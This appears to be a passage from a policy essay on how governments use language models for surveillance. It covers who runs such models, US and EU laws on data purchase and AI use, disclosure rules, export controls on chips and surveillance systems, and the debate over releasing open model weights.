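An assessment also has to find out who is using the models. In its account of the Qianyue monitoring tool, whose code referred to Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI wrote that judging the impact would require information from several parties, including "operators of any open-source models". These operators could be the people who ran the tool, who have no reason to answer, or companies that run open models for paying customers, some of which could help.

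A company that runs Llama for customers and charges by the token can usually see their prompts, just as OpenAI can. A company that rents out a bare server normally knows who pays for it and how busy it is, but not what the customer asks the model. Websites that distribute models can count downloads, but a ministry can download a model once and copy it to all its offices. A hardware dealer knows who bought an eight-chip server, but the buyer might just as well use it for weather forecasts as for surveillance.

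When an agency runs a system on its own machines, the evidence has to come from people inside the agency or with power over it. An auditor can demand a list of models, and a parliamentary committee can question the official who chose them. In a criminal trial, a defence lawyer can ask how the police came to suspect the client, and may get the name of the software and its error rate. Contractors know what they installed, and whistleblowers can reveal systems that nobody thought to ask about.

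Most of these sources work best where governments tolerate scrutiny, so a count of known deployments would be as misleading as a count of public contracts. An assessor could reduce this bias by reporting what each government has the data, hardware and staff to do, alongside its documented systems.

### Laws on data and use

A law that limits what an agency may collect, buy or do applies whether the agency uses an old model on a laptop or a new one in a data centre. This gives it an advantage over a law that limits models, since nobody can recall a model that has been downloaded.

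The clearest opportunity in the United States concerns data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that reasoning to even short periods. According to Just Security, agencies argue that these limits don't apply to data they buy, such as locations collected by apps. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

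Such a law would make surveillance harder with any model, but it would do little about the tax and health records the government already holds. Congress would need to write separate rules for how agencies share those records.

Executive rules give agencies a lot of discretion. A 2024 policy on commercial data calls for extra protection of "sensitive" information but does not explicitly include location data. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset includes a "substantial" amount of information about Americans. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Just Security found that the replacement requires respect for civil liberties without explaining how agencies should ensure it.

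Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the Pentagon has sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons, and that its dispute with Anthropic was more about personalities and politics. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write the rules. Feldstein has the better argument on surveillance, because a policy that each agency interprets for itself gives people little protection from that agency.

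The European Union's AI Act bans authorities and companies from building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and from predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile. It also bans them from using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer a person's politics or religion, but it doesn't extend that ban to inferences from what the person writes, which language models do well. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency can use them in any of these ways without breaking it.

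### Disclosure and export controls

Governments could require every agency to publish the name and version of each model it uses, where the model runs, how many records it processes and how often it is wrong. The US inventory entry for ICE's tip system includes none of these details. The requirement would also make agencies measure their models' error rates, which would be useful even if few people read the results.

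Disclosure rules that apply only to purchases would miss many small models, because an officer can download one for free and run it on an existing computer. The rules would need to require disclosure when an agency starts using a model on real people's data. Intelligence agencies would probably get an exemption, but a court or parliamentary committee could receive the same information in secret.

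The earlier calculations suggest that export controls on advanced chips could hinder camera surveillance across a large country, but not the reading of messages in a small one. Limits on computing power would also block ordinary work.

Controls on finished surveillance systems are better targeted. A 2021 European Union regulation lets governments require an export licence for technology designed for covert surveillance, including the analysis of data from communications networks, if the buyer may use it for repression. This could stop a European company from selling a platform like Lakana to Mali, but it could not stop a consultant in Bamako from building one with downloaded models.

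### Open weights and liberty

The remaining option is to stop companies from releasing the weights of powerful models, which would also take those models away from people whom governments want to watch. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, raises this objection in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. A downloaded model avoids two problems with services like ChatGPT and Claude. An activist who uses them to plan a protest sends the plan to a company, where a government can ask for it or a spy can steal it. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack a bank card that an American company will accept.

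Gladstein says the foundation has helped dozens of well-known activists use AI over the past year. Activists have used AI agents to build apps for the families of political prisoners, tools for organizing protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the government cuts off the internet. A small group could not easily have built these before. However, Gladstein doesn't say how many of them the activists built with local models. He also admits that phone-sized models are too weak to run the agents activists need.

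A local model also protects less than the argument suggests. It keeps prompts away from the company, but if the police seize the activist's laptop, they may find the whole plan on it. For some people, a hosted service in a country their government can't pressure might be safer.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union is more concerned with who controls the technology. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), he argues that open research makes it less likely that one company or country will dominate AI. Outsiders can examine an open model for bias and censorship, and sometimes fix it. For example, DeepSeek's models avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Perplexity retrained one of them to discuss them. Stanley adds that openness is a matter of degree, since a company can release a model's weights but keep its training data secret. Someone who wants to use a model for surveillance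 needs only the weights to run it in private.

The argument for restricting releases is that open weights give secret police the same privacy as activists, and secret police have much more data and better hardware. A model that helps a dissident write a leaflet can also help a ministry read everyone's messages. According to IISD, the international safety report finds that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. Developers can lose control of even a limited release. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to selected researchers, but someone leaked them, and Meta's takedown requests failed to stop them from spreading.

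Models that can do simple surveillance work are already public, so restricting new releases would mainly affect more difficult work. The police would have to wait for better local models for investigations, and activists for a local agent that can build their tools.

A restriction on open weights would also affect some users more than others. China's government could presumably still get models from Chinese companies that stopped publishing their weights, and the Pentagon has contracts with American AI companies. The restriction would matter more to a small police force or a poor state that has no such supplier, and to activists almost everywhere. It would also need China's cooperation, since the most capable open models are Chinese.

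That makes a general ban on open releases a poor tool against surveillance. Briefly delaying the release of a particular model is easier to justify if tests show that the model would let many more police forces do something harmful, such as identify anonymous writers on an ordinary computer. The tests should also measure how much the model would help these writers, for instance by rewriting their posts so that their style no longer identifies them.
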